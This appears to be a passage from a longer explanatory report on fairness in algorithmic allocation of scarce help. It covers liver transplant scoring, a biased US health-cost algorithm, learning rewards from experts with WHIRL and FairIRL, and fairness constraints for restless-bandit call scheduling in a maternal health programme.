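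In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, then announced that the work was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe is probably the researcher of that name who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on cancer patients and a second critical letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023). It is unclear whether a revised score had come into use by late 2026. Progress may be slow, since PSC Support says some changes agreed earlier had still not been implemented after more than five years.

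Until then, doctors can make up for some of the formula's effects. PSC Support describes the livers that centres allocate themselves as a lifeline for some of its patients, because clinicians can offer them to people who have not been offered one under the national score. It wants this arrangement to continue until a revised scheme has been shown to be fair. These doctors appear to be pursuing a different objective from the formula's, but nobody has inferred that objective from their decisions.

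### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known example of a badly chosen objective is a commercial algorithm that selected patients in the United States for care-management programmes, which give people with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients were the ones who needed help. It did not use race as an input.

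The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had the same priority regardless of race.

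The cost predictions were sound, as Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But cost reflected need differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average, partly because they had poorer access to it. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore reproduce the shortfall in care and count it as good health. More data or a more powerful model could not have fixed this, since either would only have predicted the same spending more precisely.

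The researchers tested the effect of the target by training new models on the same kind of data. When a model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

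That repair was fairly easy because the records already contained a better measure of need. The liver scheme's developers had no such alternative when they chose five years, though PSC Support argues that enough time has now passed to count more of the years patients gain. A new target also needs checking, because a count of chronic conditions gives mild and severe illness the same weight and misses undiagnosed illness. Patients with poor access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed illness, so some of the original bias could remain in the new target.

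## The case for learning the reward from experts

In the American hospital programme, researchers could fix the objective because the records contained a better measure of need. Supporters of learned rewards think that experts often cannot fix the objective directly. An experienced health worker may see at once that a call list has the wrong mothers on it, yet be unable to say how much each mother's listening should count. Supporters would have her correct the list and have an algorithm infer the reward that would have produced the corrected version.

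Jain and colleagues argue for learning the reward from experts in the maternal health programme. They write that mothers face such different difficulties that nobody could judge at this scale who most deserves a call. ARMMAN's staff also had goals besides reaching high-risk mothers, and the researchers found no clear way to write rewards for all these goals. Even a good hand-written reward could go out of date, because staff may change their priorities as mothers' circumstances change. The one reward the researchers wrote by hand left 388 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under the learned reward.

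### Expert judgement that simple rules miss

The argument only works if experts' decisions contain something worth learning. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from homelessness services in St. Louis. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied records from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers assigned households to services without a scoring formula. The two main options were emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is more intensive and generally does more to prevent a return to homelessness.

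The researchers first tried to reproduce the caseworkers' decisions with simple rules, using decision trees at most four levels deep. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random household that got the service higher than a random one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The short trees reached 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, while larger models reached about 0.95 and 0.94. So the caseworkers were following a fairly consistent pattern that short rules only partly captured.

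Nearly a quarter of the 12,546 decisions differed from what the short trees predicted. In 688 cases, the trees predicted emergency shelter but caseworkers gave transitional housing. The researchers used a separate model to estimate how much this change reduced each household's risk of becoming homeless again. Caseworkers had no access to these estimates, yet the average reduction was larger than would be expected from picking 688 households at random from those predicted to get shelter. In the 749 opposite cases, where caseworkers gave shelter instead of transitional housing, the households did not lose significantly more than a random group would have.

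This suggests the caseworkers knew something useful. But the benefits are a model's estimates, not trial results, and the caseworkers mostly made these exceptions for less vulnerable households. A reward learned from their decisions would probably include some preference for households likely to do well, which some people would not consider fair.

St. Louis later adopted vulnerability scores based on questionnaires. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, compared two of these scores with caseworkers' actual allocations and found that neither predicted them well. Large language models asked to rank the same households did even worse. So caseworkers still seem to weigh things the scores leave out, although a poor match does not show whether their judgement is better or worse than the scores.

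### Inferring a reward from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to search for a reward under which a given set of decisions would make sense, whereas planning normally starts with a reward and works out a policy.

The simpler alternative is to copy the expert's decisions, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. A model learns to predict, from a woman's details and current state, whether the expert would call her. This can work well while conditions stay the same. But if the number of callers doubled, or women began to respond differently, the expert's old decisions would be a poor guide to what the expert would do now. A learned reward can go back into the planner with the new budget and predictions. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) adds that rewards can help auditors understand what a decision-maker appears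 to value.

Many rewards could be consistent with the same decisions, so an IRL method needs a way to compare them. One common choice is maximum likelihood. The method takes a candidate reward, works out the policy that follows from it, and asks how probable the recorded decisions would be under that policy. For a restless bandit, the quantity to maximise is

score(reward) = sum, over all records, weeks and women, of log P(this woman's action | everyone's states that week, reward)

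The full probability of a record also depends on how likely each woman was to start or stop listening. But those chances do not depend on the reward, so they drop out of the comparison.

Mothers R and S from the earlier example illustrate the effect. Both are high-risk, but R responds to calls much more strongly. Suppose that neither listens throughout ten weeks with one call a week, and that the expert calls each of them five times. A reward under which S has a 1% chance of each call scores about −46 (using natural logarithms). A reward that gives each woman a 50% chance scores about −14, which is the best possible. That score requires the two women's indices to be equal. R's w when not listening is 0.56 and S's is 0.14, so the reward must weight S's listening four times as heavily as R's.

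### How WHIRL turns an instruction into a reward

Jain and colleagues present their algorithm, WHIRL (short for Whittle-IRL), as the first IRL method for restless bandits. IRL usually needs a full record of an expert's decisions, but no health worker could say which of 2,127 women she would call in each of ten weeks. WHIRL instead takes an instruction about groups, called a directive, and generates the detailed decisions from it. The process has six steps.

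1. ARMMAN's service call manager sees who received calls over the past ten weeks, broken down by features such as income, education, language and phone ownership, and by the women's state at the time.
2. The manager gives a directive. In the main example it was to move calls from mothers with risk scores of 0 or 1 to mothers with scores of 2 or 3.
3. An algorithm goes back through the call records week by week. It takes calls away from women in the first group and gives them to randomly chosen women in the second group who had no call that week.
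4. WHIRL searches for the reward that makes these edited records most likely.
5. A what-if simulation runs the programme for ten more weeks under the old and new rewards. The manager sees how calls and listening would change for each group.
6. If the manager approves, the new reward determines the next call lists. If not, the manager gives new feedback and the process repeats.

In the edited records, which Jain and colleagues call "expert trajectories", an algorithm chose the individual calls to match an expert's instruction. The listening data still reflect the original calls. If a woman resumed listening after a call that the algorithm then reassigned, the edited record still shows her resuming. This does not spoil the fitting, which depends only on whom the expert would call given each week's states, but the old policy helped produce those states.

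The directive in turn rests on ARMMAN's hand-written risk score, which gives a mother one point each for low education, low income and not owning her phone. In the simulation, mothers with two or three points count as high-risk. ARMMAN has found that the score correlates strongly with later health outcomes, but people still chose the three factors, the thresholds and the equal weights, and decided that a high score should bring more calls. WHIRL learned only how to turn that priority into numbers for each woman.

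The fitting in step 4 needs a change to the usual call list. An ordinary Whittle policy calls only the top K women, so any edited record that includes a call to someone else has a probability of zero. A small change in the reward also usually leaves the list the same, which gives the algorithm no indication of which way to adjust it. WHIRL therefore uses a *soft top-K* policy, which gives every woman some chance of a call, rising with her index. A randomness setting of 0 reproduces the ordinary list, and 1 makes the calls completely random. The researchers got their best results at 0.01. They also argue that some randomness suits human planners, who are not perfectly consistent.

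WHIRL starts with every reward at zero and improves them by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each number in the direction that raises the likelihood. To find that direction, it multiplies three rates of change:

change in score per unit of reward = (score per unit of call probability) × (call probability per unit of index) × (index per unit of reward)

The last factor is simple when there are two states. Since index = (r1 − r0) × w, raising r1 by some amount raises the index by w times that amount, and raising r0 lowers it by the same amount. If a woman gets more calls in the edited records than the current policy would give her, the update raises her reward for listening and lowers her reward for not listening. The rewards settle after about 30 rounds, with a separate reward for each woman in each state, or 4,254 rewards for the 2,127 women.

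### Where the even spread of calls comes from

The random reassignment in step 3 strongly affects the result. The directive does not specify which high-risk mothers should get the extra calls, so the algorithm treats all the eligible ones alike. Jain and colleagues justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which here means adding no preference that the expert did not state. Apart from the calls high-risk mothers had already received, the edited records therefore amount to a lottery among these mothers, and WHIRL learns the reward whose call lists most resemble that lottery.

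Because index = D × w, the lists can resemble a lottery only if women with a low w have a high D, as with R and S. S's D is four times R's only to make up for her weaker response to calls, and nobody at ARMMAN judged that she matters four times as much.

So the simulation probably treated high-risk mothers evenly more because of the random reassignment than because of anything an expert knew. The researchers chose that rule themselves, and it amounts to a principle of fairness, that everyone in the favoured group should have an equal chance. It is a sensible default, but it means the 388-against-7 result largely compares ranking high-risk mothers by response with approximating a lottery among them, either of which a person could have chosen directly.

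A real lottery would also have spread the calls evenly, but Jain and colleagues did not test one. The learned reward should time calls better than a lottery. A woman's D multiplies her index in both states, so she still ranks higher when a call would help her more. In the earlier examples, that is when she has stopped listening. A lottery would call her just as often in weeks when she was already listening. It is unclear how much extra listening the better timing would bring.

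The compensation also ties the learned reward to the current predictions. Suppose new data showed that S responds to calls as well as R does. Under the old reward, S's listening would still count four times as much as R's, so S would rank far above R. Because WHIRL learns a separate reward for each woman, someone who has just joined the programme also has no reward until WHIRL can run again on records that include her. These limits remove much of the flexibility that makes a reward more useful than a copy of past decisions.

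### Accuracy and scale

Jain and colleagues tested whether WHIRL recovers the policy behind a set of decisions by using synthetic data, for which they knew the original policy. They created populations with random rewards and transition probabilities, generated decisions from a soft top-K Whittle policy, and gave WHIRL the decisions but not the rewards. They then measured how far the call probabilities under the learned reward were from the original ones.

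WHIRL was more accurate than two established methods, maximum entropy IRL and a Bayesian method called MAP-BIRL, on a problem with two people, one call and three time steps. All three became slightly less accurate after five example records, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. WHIRL also came close to the original policy for populations of 50, 100 and 200 people when it learned from only three records.

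The other methods could not be compared at that size because they treat the whole population as a single system. When each person can be in one of two states, every extra person doubles the number of combinations, and these methods became unusable beyond six people. WHIRL calculates each person's index separately, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the population, which is a real advance for a programme with thousands of mothers.

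The tests show that the fitting works when its assumptions hold, but the accuracy result is less informative about real experts. The decisions in the tests came from the same kind of policy that WHIRL assumes, and WHIRL was given the true transition probabilities. In practice, a health worker does not calculate Whittle indices, and the programme has only rough estimates of the transition probabilities.

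### What the directives achieved

In the what-if simulation for the main directive, calls shifted strongly from lower-risk to high-risk mothers. High-risk mothers then heard more messages, while lower-risk mothers heard less. Jain and colleagues think this trade-off may be acceptable because ARMMAN believes high-risk mothers have more to gain.

They also tried other directives, averaging the results over 60 simulations. The percentages below are changes for the group each directive favours.

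| Directive | Calls | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk mothers | +18% | +0.3% |
| Move calls from Marathi speakers who listened last week to speakers of other languages who did not | +16% for speakers of other languages | +0.4% |
| Move calls from well-educated women with their own phones to less-educated women who use a relative's phone | +25% for less-educated women; +54% for women without their own phone | +0.4%; +1% |
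| Move calls from women with a small predicted response to women with a large one | +260% | +11% |

Most of the listening gains are tiny, partly because even a large percentage increase in calls reaches few people. If the first directive used the same 71 calls a week, an 18% rise for high-risk mothers means at most 11 extra calls a week among 597 women. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the smallest gains may be noise in the simulation. Small gains matter less if the goal is to share calls more fairly, which the directives did, but disadvantaged mothers in the simulation heard almost no additional health information.

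The exception is the directive about predicted response, which uses the lift when a woman is not listening. This directive has by far the largest gain, but it favours the women whom calls help most and has little to do with fairness. The size of the gain is surprising because the 0/1 reward already favours women with a large lift. Perhaps there was room for improvement because that reward also accounts for how long the effect lasts. The 11% gain applies only to the favoured women, so it does not show that listening rose overall.

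A more complex example best shows why someone might want a reward instead of a copy. ARMMAN's messages repeat some content, so a mother who hears at least one message every three weeks may get most of the information. Jain and colleagues therefore tracked three weeks of listening, which gives eight states. Each state is written as three digits, with 1 for a week when she listened, 0 for a week when she did not, and the latest week last. The manager's directive was to move all calls from states 111, 101, 110, 011 and 001 to states 000, 100 and 010.

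Calls moved largely as the manager wanted. Women spent less time in states 000 (all three weeks missed) and 111 (all three heard), and more time in the states between. Women in state 110 got more calls, even though the directive was meant to move calls away from them. According to the researchers, this is because a woman in 110 who misses another week moves to 100, and one more miss takes her to 000, which an early call can prevent.

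If that explanation is right, the learned reward captured the purpose of the directive better than its literal wording did. A model that only copied the edited records would have had no basis for calling women in 110 more often. But calling them more often also departs from what the manager asked for, and a manager with a good reason to move calls away from that state would have to notice the change in the what-if simulation.

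That simulation is also the main protection against a bad directive, but it reports calls and listening only by group. Under the hand-written reward, the high-risk group as a whole received plenty of calls, so a manager looking at group totals might well have approved it. The researchers found the problem by plotting each high-risk mother's chance of a call. Adding that plot to the what-if step would be easy and would probably help more than further group statistics.

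WHIRL does not seem to have been deployed. In 2024 its developers wrote that it needed more work before deployment, including tests with managers in different Indian states, who may have different priorities. Verma and colleagues, reviewing the SAHELI project up to its end in summer 2025, still describe the 0/1 reward and do not mention WHIRL. They name language models as a newer way for users to steer the system. So the evidence that a learned reward improves how calls are allocated comes only from simulation.

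### Recovering fairness preferences from decisions

A WHIRL directive states which group to favour. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to recover a preference for fairness from decisions alone. In their example, an algorithm would study the past decisions of a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness, infer how the board balanced fairness against other aims, and apply the same balance elsewhere.

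Their method, FairIRL, builds the reward out of standard fairness measures. A simple version is

reward = a × accuracy − b × (gap in approval rates) − c × (gap in approval rates among qualified people)

where each gap is the difference between two groups, such as White and non-White applicants. A decision-maker with no first gap satisfies *demographic parity*, and one with no second gap satisfies *equal opportunity*. The weights a, b and c describe how much the expert cares about each aim, and the algorithm has to find them. The version that Blandin and Kash tested used 12 measures, including the separate approval and rejection rates for each group.

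FairIRL learns its weights by repeated comparison rather than by maximising a likelihood. It first scores the expert's decisions and those of a randomly chosen decision rule on all 12 measures. It then finds the weights that best separate the two sets of scores, and works out the best possible rule for those weights. It adds that rule to the comparison and repeats the process until the expert is hard to tell apart from the learned rules. In the paper's tests, this took fewer than 15 rounds.

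The method also has to allow for experts' honest mistakes. An admissions board does not know which applicants will do well, but the training data record how they did. An algorithm could therefore wrongly infer that the board meant to reject good applicants. To prevent this, Blandin and Kash require the learned rule to make the same decision about people who look identical, whatever their outcomes. Any system that learns from past allocations faces the same problem, because experts choose with less information than the records later contain.

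The "experts" in these tests were four algorithms rather than human decision-makers. Other researchers had designed them for particular fairness goals, so the weights FairIRL learned could be checked against those goals. On a dataset where the task was to predict people's income, FairIRL learned large weights on demographic parity and equal opportunity from the experts designed for each. A third expert aimed for equal error rates across groups, which was not one of the 12 measures, but FairIRL could approximate that goal by combining two that were.

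The researchers then tested whether the preferences would carry over to a different population. They learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train new rules for Mississippi, where average incomes are much lower. They compared the results with the same expert algorithms trained directly on Mississippi data. FairIRL came closer to these experts on most measures than a model that copied the Massachusetts decisions did. The exceptions were two measures of how reliable predictions are in each group, for two of the experts. FairIRL could also transfer weights from the income data to a dataset on house prices, where copying was impossible because the inputs were different.

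This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer to new data better than a copy of the expert's decisions. But on the original income data, FairIRL did slightly worse than copying for the fourth expert, which kept prediction errors within a limit for each group. None of the 12 measures expresses that goal directly. It is more natural to count this result as a failure, since the task was to recover the expert's goal. Blandin and Kash instead call it a favourable trade, because the learned rule did better on other kinds of fairness.

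The measures are therefore a hand-written part of the learned reward, and they limit which values the method can find. FairIRL's fairness measures are all group rates, so it could not detect when some members of a group are excluded. If FairIRL learned from an expert who shared calls widely among high-risk mothers, it could match the group's share of calls while giving all of those calls to the same few women.

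### Learned rewards and real transplant decisions

Real decisions are a harder test because the expert's true objective is unknown. In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) studied US clinicians' decisions to accept or decline livers offered to their patients. They compared how well several methods predicted decisions not used to train them.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Copying with a simple linear model | 0.798 |
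| Copying with a neural network | 0.803 |
| Copying, with limits on the reward that the decisions imply | 0.797 |
| Assuming that clinicians maximise estimated survival | 0.553 |
| Letting clinicians' priorities change with experience | 0.824 |

The survival-based method was barely better than guessing at predicting clinicians' decisions. It adapts counterfactual IRL, which explains decisions by what would have happened under each option. The method estimated how long each patient would live with and without the liver, used these estimates as the reward, and predicted that the clinician would choose the option with the longer estimated survival. Chan and colleagues think it did badly because its causal assumptions were unrealistic. It assumes that clinicians know the true effect of accepting a liver and that the researchers can estimate that effect from past records.

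This is the clearest case here of a reward-based method doing worse than simple copying on real decisions. It is weaker evidence against learned rewards in general, because this version did not adjust its reward to fit what clinicians chose. But WHIRL makes a related assumption when it fits its rewards, which is that the estimated transition probabilities are correct. If those probabilities understate how well a woman responds to calls, WHIRL will raise her reward to compensate, and the error will look like a value judgement.

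The most accurate method assumed that clinicians learn, so it let the importance of each factor change as they saw the results of earlier decisions. MELD, an American score for how sick a liver patient is, dominated acceptance decisions when it came into use in 2002. Its influence then declined as clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single number. A fixed reward fitted to the whole period would average these priorities into a set that perhaps no clinician ever held. The method was modestly more accurate than copying clinicians' decisions, but knowing how priorities changed may be more useful than the extra accuracy.

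Hüyük and colleagues apply a similar idea to choosing which patient on the waiting list should receive an available liver. Their model describes each decision by a weighted sum of eight features, including age, blood-group mismatch and whether the patient is on dialysis, and the weights can change from one decision to the next. They use records of American patients who registered between 1995 and 2020, and aim to show policymakers whether a new guideline has changed what doctors do. Nobody has yet written down the objective of the British doctors who allocate some livers outside the national score, and researchers could use the same approach to infer it.

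All of this work tests how well models predict or explain what experts did, and an accurate model of unfair decisions would reproduce the unfairness. None of it tests whether a reward learned from real decisions would produce a fairer allocation.

### Learning within a guarantee

One response to that risk is to learn from experts but restrict what the algorithm can learn. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima do this for dividing a set of items among several people in *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (2024). They start with round robin, in which people take turns choosing their favourite remaining item. The result is always *envy-free up to one good*, whatever the order of turns. This means that if one person prefers another's share, removing a single item from that share is enough to end the envy.

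Their neural network learns only the order of turns from examples of past allocations. It can therefore match an expert's preferences more closely but can never break the fairness condition, even if the examples do. In their experiments, it matched the example allocations better than ordinary round robin and an existing neural network did. The examples came from an existing algorithm, so the method has not yet been tested on human decisions.

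The guarantee is only as useful as its condition, and every possible allocation of livers would meet this one. Each patient receives at most one organ, and removing it would leave nothing to envy. Even an allocation that never offered an organ to anyone under 45 would pass. A planner who wanted to protect younger patients, or high-risk mothers who respond weakly to calls, would have to write a condition that protects them.

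## The case for writing fairness into the objective

Many researchers who work on restless bandits would keep the reward simple and write a separate fairness condition specifying how to share the help. They think the source of the reward matters less than what the planner does with it. The planner allocates scarce help to maximise a total, which can be just as high when a few people gain a lot as when many gain a little. A learned reward may spread help more widely, but it goes into the same planner and so guarantees nobody a call.

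### Exclusion without a faulty reward

If this diagnosis is right, we should expect some people to miss out even when everyone has the same simple reward. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated that case with 100 people, ten of whom could get help in each of 1,000 rounds. An equal split would have helped each person 100 times. Under a Whittle policy, almost half the people never got any help.

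The repaired reward in the maternal health simulation excluded a larger share, 65% of high-risk mothers, but the two simulations differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, exclusion on this scale can happen without a badly written reward. Li and Varakantham add that people who get no help may end up in a state where help does less for them, which lowers their priority further.

A strict utilitarian might see nothing wrong with any of this. Herlihy and colleagues contrast that view with an egalitarian one, which favours equal shares, and a prioritarian one, which puts the worst-off first. They treat the people who would otherwise get no help as the worst-off. They also argue that fairness matters in practice, because staff who find an efficient allocation unacceptable may abandon it for an equal but much less effective one.

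### A guaranteed minimum

One remedy is to promise everyone help within ten weeks. But a Whittle index is calculated separately for each person, and whether she gets help in time depends on how she ranks against everyone else. Raising a woman's index when her turn is overdue could work if she were the only one. If everyone's index can rise in the same way, many women may tie, and some will still miss their turn.

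Herlihy and colleagues therefore left the index behind and gave each person a fixed chance of help, p, in every round:

ℓ ≤ p ≤ u for every person, and all the p's add up to K

Here ℓ is the floor, u is the ceiling and K is the budget. The floor cannot be higher than K divided by the number of people, which is an equal share.

Their method, ProbFair, chooses the p's by working out how much of the time each person would spend in the good state in the long run:

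f(p) = a / (1 − b + a)

In this formula, a is the chance of moving from the bad state to the good one and b is the chance of staying in the good one, both averaged over rounds with and without help. For mother S from the earlier example, a 10% chance of a call gives a = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21 and b = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.605. She would listen in 34.7% of weeks, compared with 33.3% if she never got a call. ProbFair searches for the p's with the highest total f. A random draw in each round then picks exactly K people, and each person's chance of being picked is their p.

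The *price of fairness* is the total benefit that a planner gives up for a fairer allocation. Herlihy and colleagues measured it by simulating 100 people over 180 rounds, with 20 people helped in each round. In the table, 100% is the improvement that a Whittle policy achieves over giving no help. Unevenness is the distance from an equal split, scaled so that the Whittle policy scores 100.

| Rule | Benefit kept | Unevenness |
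|---|---|---|
| Whittle policy | 100% | 100 |
| ProbFair, floor of 5.6% per round | 89% | 82 |
| ProbFair, floor of 10% per round | 81% | 60 |
| Fixed rotation | 57% | 0 |
| Random choice | 50% | 10 |

With 20 places for 100 people, an equal share is a 20% chance of a place per round. Guaranteeing everyone at least half of that, or 10%, reduced the total benefit by about a fifth, while full equality reduced it by nearly half. The floor still leaves the allocation uneven, and some people get only the floor. Among people whose f rises faster and faster with p, ProbFair sets all but at most one at either the floor or the ceiling.

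A simpler rule did slightly better on both measures. It followed the Whittle ranking but reserved some places, at random points in each period, for people who had not yet had their minimum. With the same minimum as the lower floor, it kept 91% of the benefit with an unevenness of 74. ProbFair has the advantage of a proof that its result is close to the best possible among rules that use fixed chances.

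ProbFair also ignores each person's current state. With no floor, this reduced the benefit by only 2.6%, but that simulation revealed a person's state only after they received help. ARMMAN knows every week who has listened, so ignoring that information would probably reduce its benefit more.

Li and Varakantham guarantee a frequency instead of a chance. Their condition is

number of times a person gets help in any L rounds ≥ η

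The planner follows the Whittle ranking until someone is about to miss their minimum number of turns, then gives that person the place of whoever ranks lowest among the K people due for help. Waiting until the last moment is provably optimal under certain conditions on the transition probabilities. In simulations with a minimum of two turns (η = 2) in every L rounds, the requirement reduced performance modestly when L was 30 or 50 and greatly when it was 15. Taken literally, the strictest target was impossible, since two turns each for 100 people would take 200 places and 15 rounds supplied only 150. The rule tested was probably looser, but the example shows why a planner should check that there are enough places before promising a minimum.

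They also suggest applying the minimum to a whole region or community. That would be easier to satisfy, but it would not help the excluded mothers in the maternal health simulation, because their group already had plenty of calls.

### Randomised selection

A planner can also avoid promises and make the ranking less rigid. In Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, the method, SoftFair, turns the value of helping each person, λ, into a chance of selection:

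chance of person i = exp(c × λ of person i) / sum of exp(c × λ) over everyone

The planner draws K people this way without replacement. If c is very large, the people with the highest values almost always win, and if c is close to zero, the draw is almost an even lottery. Everyone has some chance, but it may be too small to matter. Suppose two women compete for one call and their values differ by 0.42. The woman with the lower value has a 30% chance of getting the call when c is 2, but only a 1.5% chance when c is 10.

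In a simulation of patients using breathing machines for sleep apnoea, SoftFair kept 93% of the benefit, compared with 79% for random choice. The spread of help can be expressed as the equivalent number of people sharing it equally. Out of 100 patients, that number was about 72 under SoftFair, 96 under random choice, and 14 under a rule that picked whoever would gain most in the next round. Fairness reduced the benefit by unusually little here because the simulated patients were nearly alike. In the earlier simulation, where people differed more, random choice kept 50%.

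SoftFair's definition of fairness is a strange fit for the maternal health problem. Under it, the planner must never favor one choice over another that would bring more long-term reward. A mother who responds weakly to calls could therefore have a lower chance of getting one than a strong responder in her group, but never a higher chance, however great her need, unless the reward already reflected that need.

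### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Instead of adding a rule about calls, a planner can change how individual benefits add up. *Alpha-fairness* does this with a single number, α, which says how strongly to favour people who have little. If u is the benefit that each person or group receives, the planner maximises

sum of u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

or the sum of log u when α is 1. At α = 0, this is the ordinary total. As α grows, an extra unit counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. In the limit, only the worst-off matter.

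*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives exact solutions for dividing a single budget. If every unit of help costs the same and brings person i a benefit of r, that person's share is proportional to r^(1/α − 1). Suppose a planner has 100 calls to divide between two groups, and a call brings a benefit of 4 in group A and 1 in group B.

| α | Calls to A and B | Benefit to A and B | Total benefit | Price of fairness |
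|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 400, 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80, 20 | 320, 20 | 340 | 15% |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 200, 50 | 250 | 38% |
| 2 | 33, 67 | 133, 67 | 200 | 50% |
| No limit | 20, 80 | 80, 80 | 160 | 60% |

At α = 1, both groups get the same number of calls regardless of how well they respond. Below 1, the group that responds better gets more calls, and above 1 the group that responds worse does. The formula therefore covers quite different ideas of fairness, from a modest correction to equal results, and the planner has to choose one.

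The planner also has to decide which benefits count. In the table, everyone's benefit without the calls is set at zero. If group B already had 100 units of benefit from elsewhere, it would get 60 calls instead of 80 in the last row. ARMMAN's view that lower-risk mothers have other resources and social support is a judgement of this kind.

Underestimating a group's benefit can give it too few calls or too many, depending on α. If a call to group B brings a benefit of 2 but the model predicts 1, then at α = 0.5 group B gets 20 calls when it should get 33. As α grows without limit, group B's allocation approaches 80 calls and its real benefit approaches 160, twice group A's, so a rule meant to equalise results creates a new gap. At α = 1, the error doesn't change the allocation.

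For this reason, Wang and Chen include the fairness objective when training the predictive model. They tested this on the patient records from the American hospital study, using benefits they constructed from chronic illness and avoidable costs. At α = 2, a simple model trained only for accuracy produced allocations 19% short of the best possible fairness score. Adding the allocation objective to its training cut the shortfall to 13%. With a larger neural network, the shortfall fell only from 13.9% to 12.9%, and at lower values of α the improvement disappeared. A planner who cares a great deal about the worst-off therefore has more reason to worry about prediction errors.

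They also apply the formula twice, first within each group and then across groups, so that exclusion within a group and gaps between groups both lower the score.

Alpha-fairness is hard to build into a restless bandit because, with two states, changing the reward in the same way for everyone changes D by the same amount for everyone and leaves the call list as it was. Herlihy and colleagues simulated a reward that heavily penalised time in the bad state. It kept 85% of the benefit, but the help was still 96% as uneven as under the ordinary Whittle policy. To share help more fairly, the algorithm has to track what each person has already received.

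### Keeping track of past help

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, do this without retraining anything. Their method, GIFF, starts from existing estimates of how much each person would gain in the long run and adjusts them:

new value = (1 − β) × estimated gain + β × (improvement in fairness + correction)

The fairness term measures how much a chosen fairness score would rise if this person got the help. The correction lowers the value when someone worse off could use the same help. β sets the weight on fairness.

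Suppose mother R has already had ten calls worth 0.56 each, and mother S has had one worth 0.14. Using the log score without the correction, another call to R would improve fairness by 0.10, and another call to S would improve it by 0.69. With β at 0.5, the adjusted value of a call is 0.33 for R and 0.42 for S, so S gets the call even though R would gain four times as much from it.

Kumar and Yeoh also show that the output lost to fairness depends on the period over which a planner wants equality. In their example, four people compete for one job over 100 steps, and every handover loses a step of output. Total output is 100 if one person keeps the job and 50 if people constantly take turns. With long turns, each person gets 24, for a total of 96. GIFF came close to that result after a search over its two settings.

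Researchers tested GIFF on homelessness data, aiming to even out the average risk of a return to homelessness between groups of households. They repeated the test for 38 household features, such as race and family size. For 90% of the features, GIFF could cut the inequality score by 60%, although the size of the cut depends on how much extra homelessness the planner will accept overall. The scores compare group averages, so they would miss exclusion within a group.

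### A second look at the maternal health comparison

These methods suggest another way to interpret the difference between the hand-written reward, under which 388 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call, and WHIRL, under which 7 had none. Jain and colleagues present the difference as evidence for learning the reward, but the two rewards differed in more than whether they were written by hand or learned.

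The random reassignment in WHIRL's training records probably produced much of the evenness, as the previous section explained. WHIRL could also set a separate reward for each woman, while the hand-written reward treated everyone in a group alike and so could not change the order within the group. Jain and colleagues did not try the hand-written reward with a fairness constraint.

The selection rule may also have mattered. WHIRL learns with a soft rule that gives everyone some chance of a call. Jain and colleagues do not specify whether the simulations behind the two figures used that rule or a strict rule that picks only the top 71. If the two rewards were simulated with different rules, some of the contrast would come from that difference.

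A person could write each high-risk mother's reward with a short formula, setting D to 1/w, where w is her value when she is not listening. Every high-risk mother who has stopped listening then has an index of exactly 1. If the planner breaks ties at random, the call list becomes a lottery among these women. High-risk mothers who are still listening usually rank lower, because a call does less for them.

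In practice, health workers could skip the formula and draw 71 names each week from the high-risk mothers who did not listen to the last message. There would probably be enough of these mothers, since ARMMAN had already removed the regular listeners when it narrowed 7,668 women to the 2,127 eligible for calls.

### Drawing lots and taking turns

Even a lottery that ignores listening would beat WHIRL on the measure Jain and colleagues used. It would give each of the 597 high-risk mothers an 11.9% chance of a call every week, so nobody would have a zero chance, whereas 7 women do under WHIRL.

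In any one ten-week period, though, about 168 women would get no call, while about 200 would get two or more. A rota avoids this waste by calling 568 women in the first eight weeks and the remaining 29 in the ninth, which leaves 113 calls for second attempts by the end of week ten.

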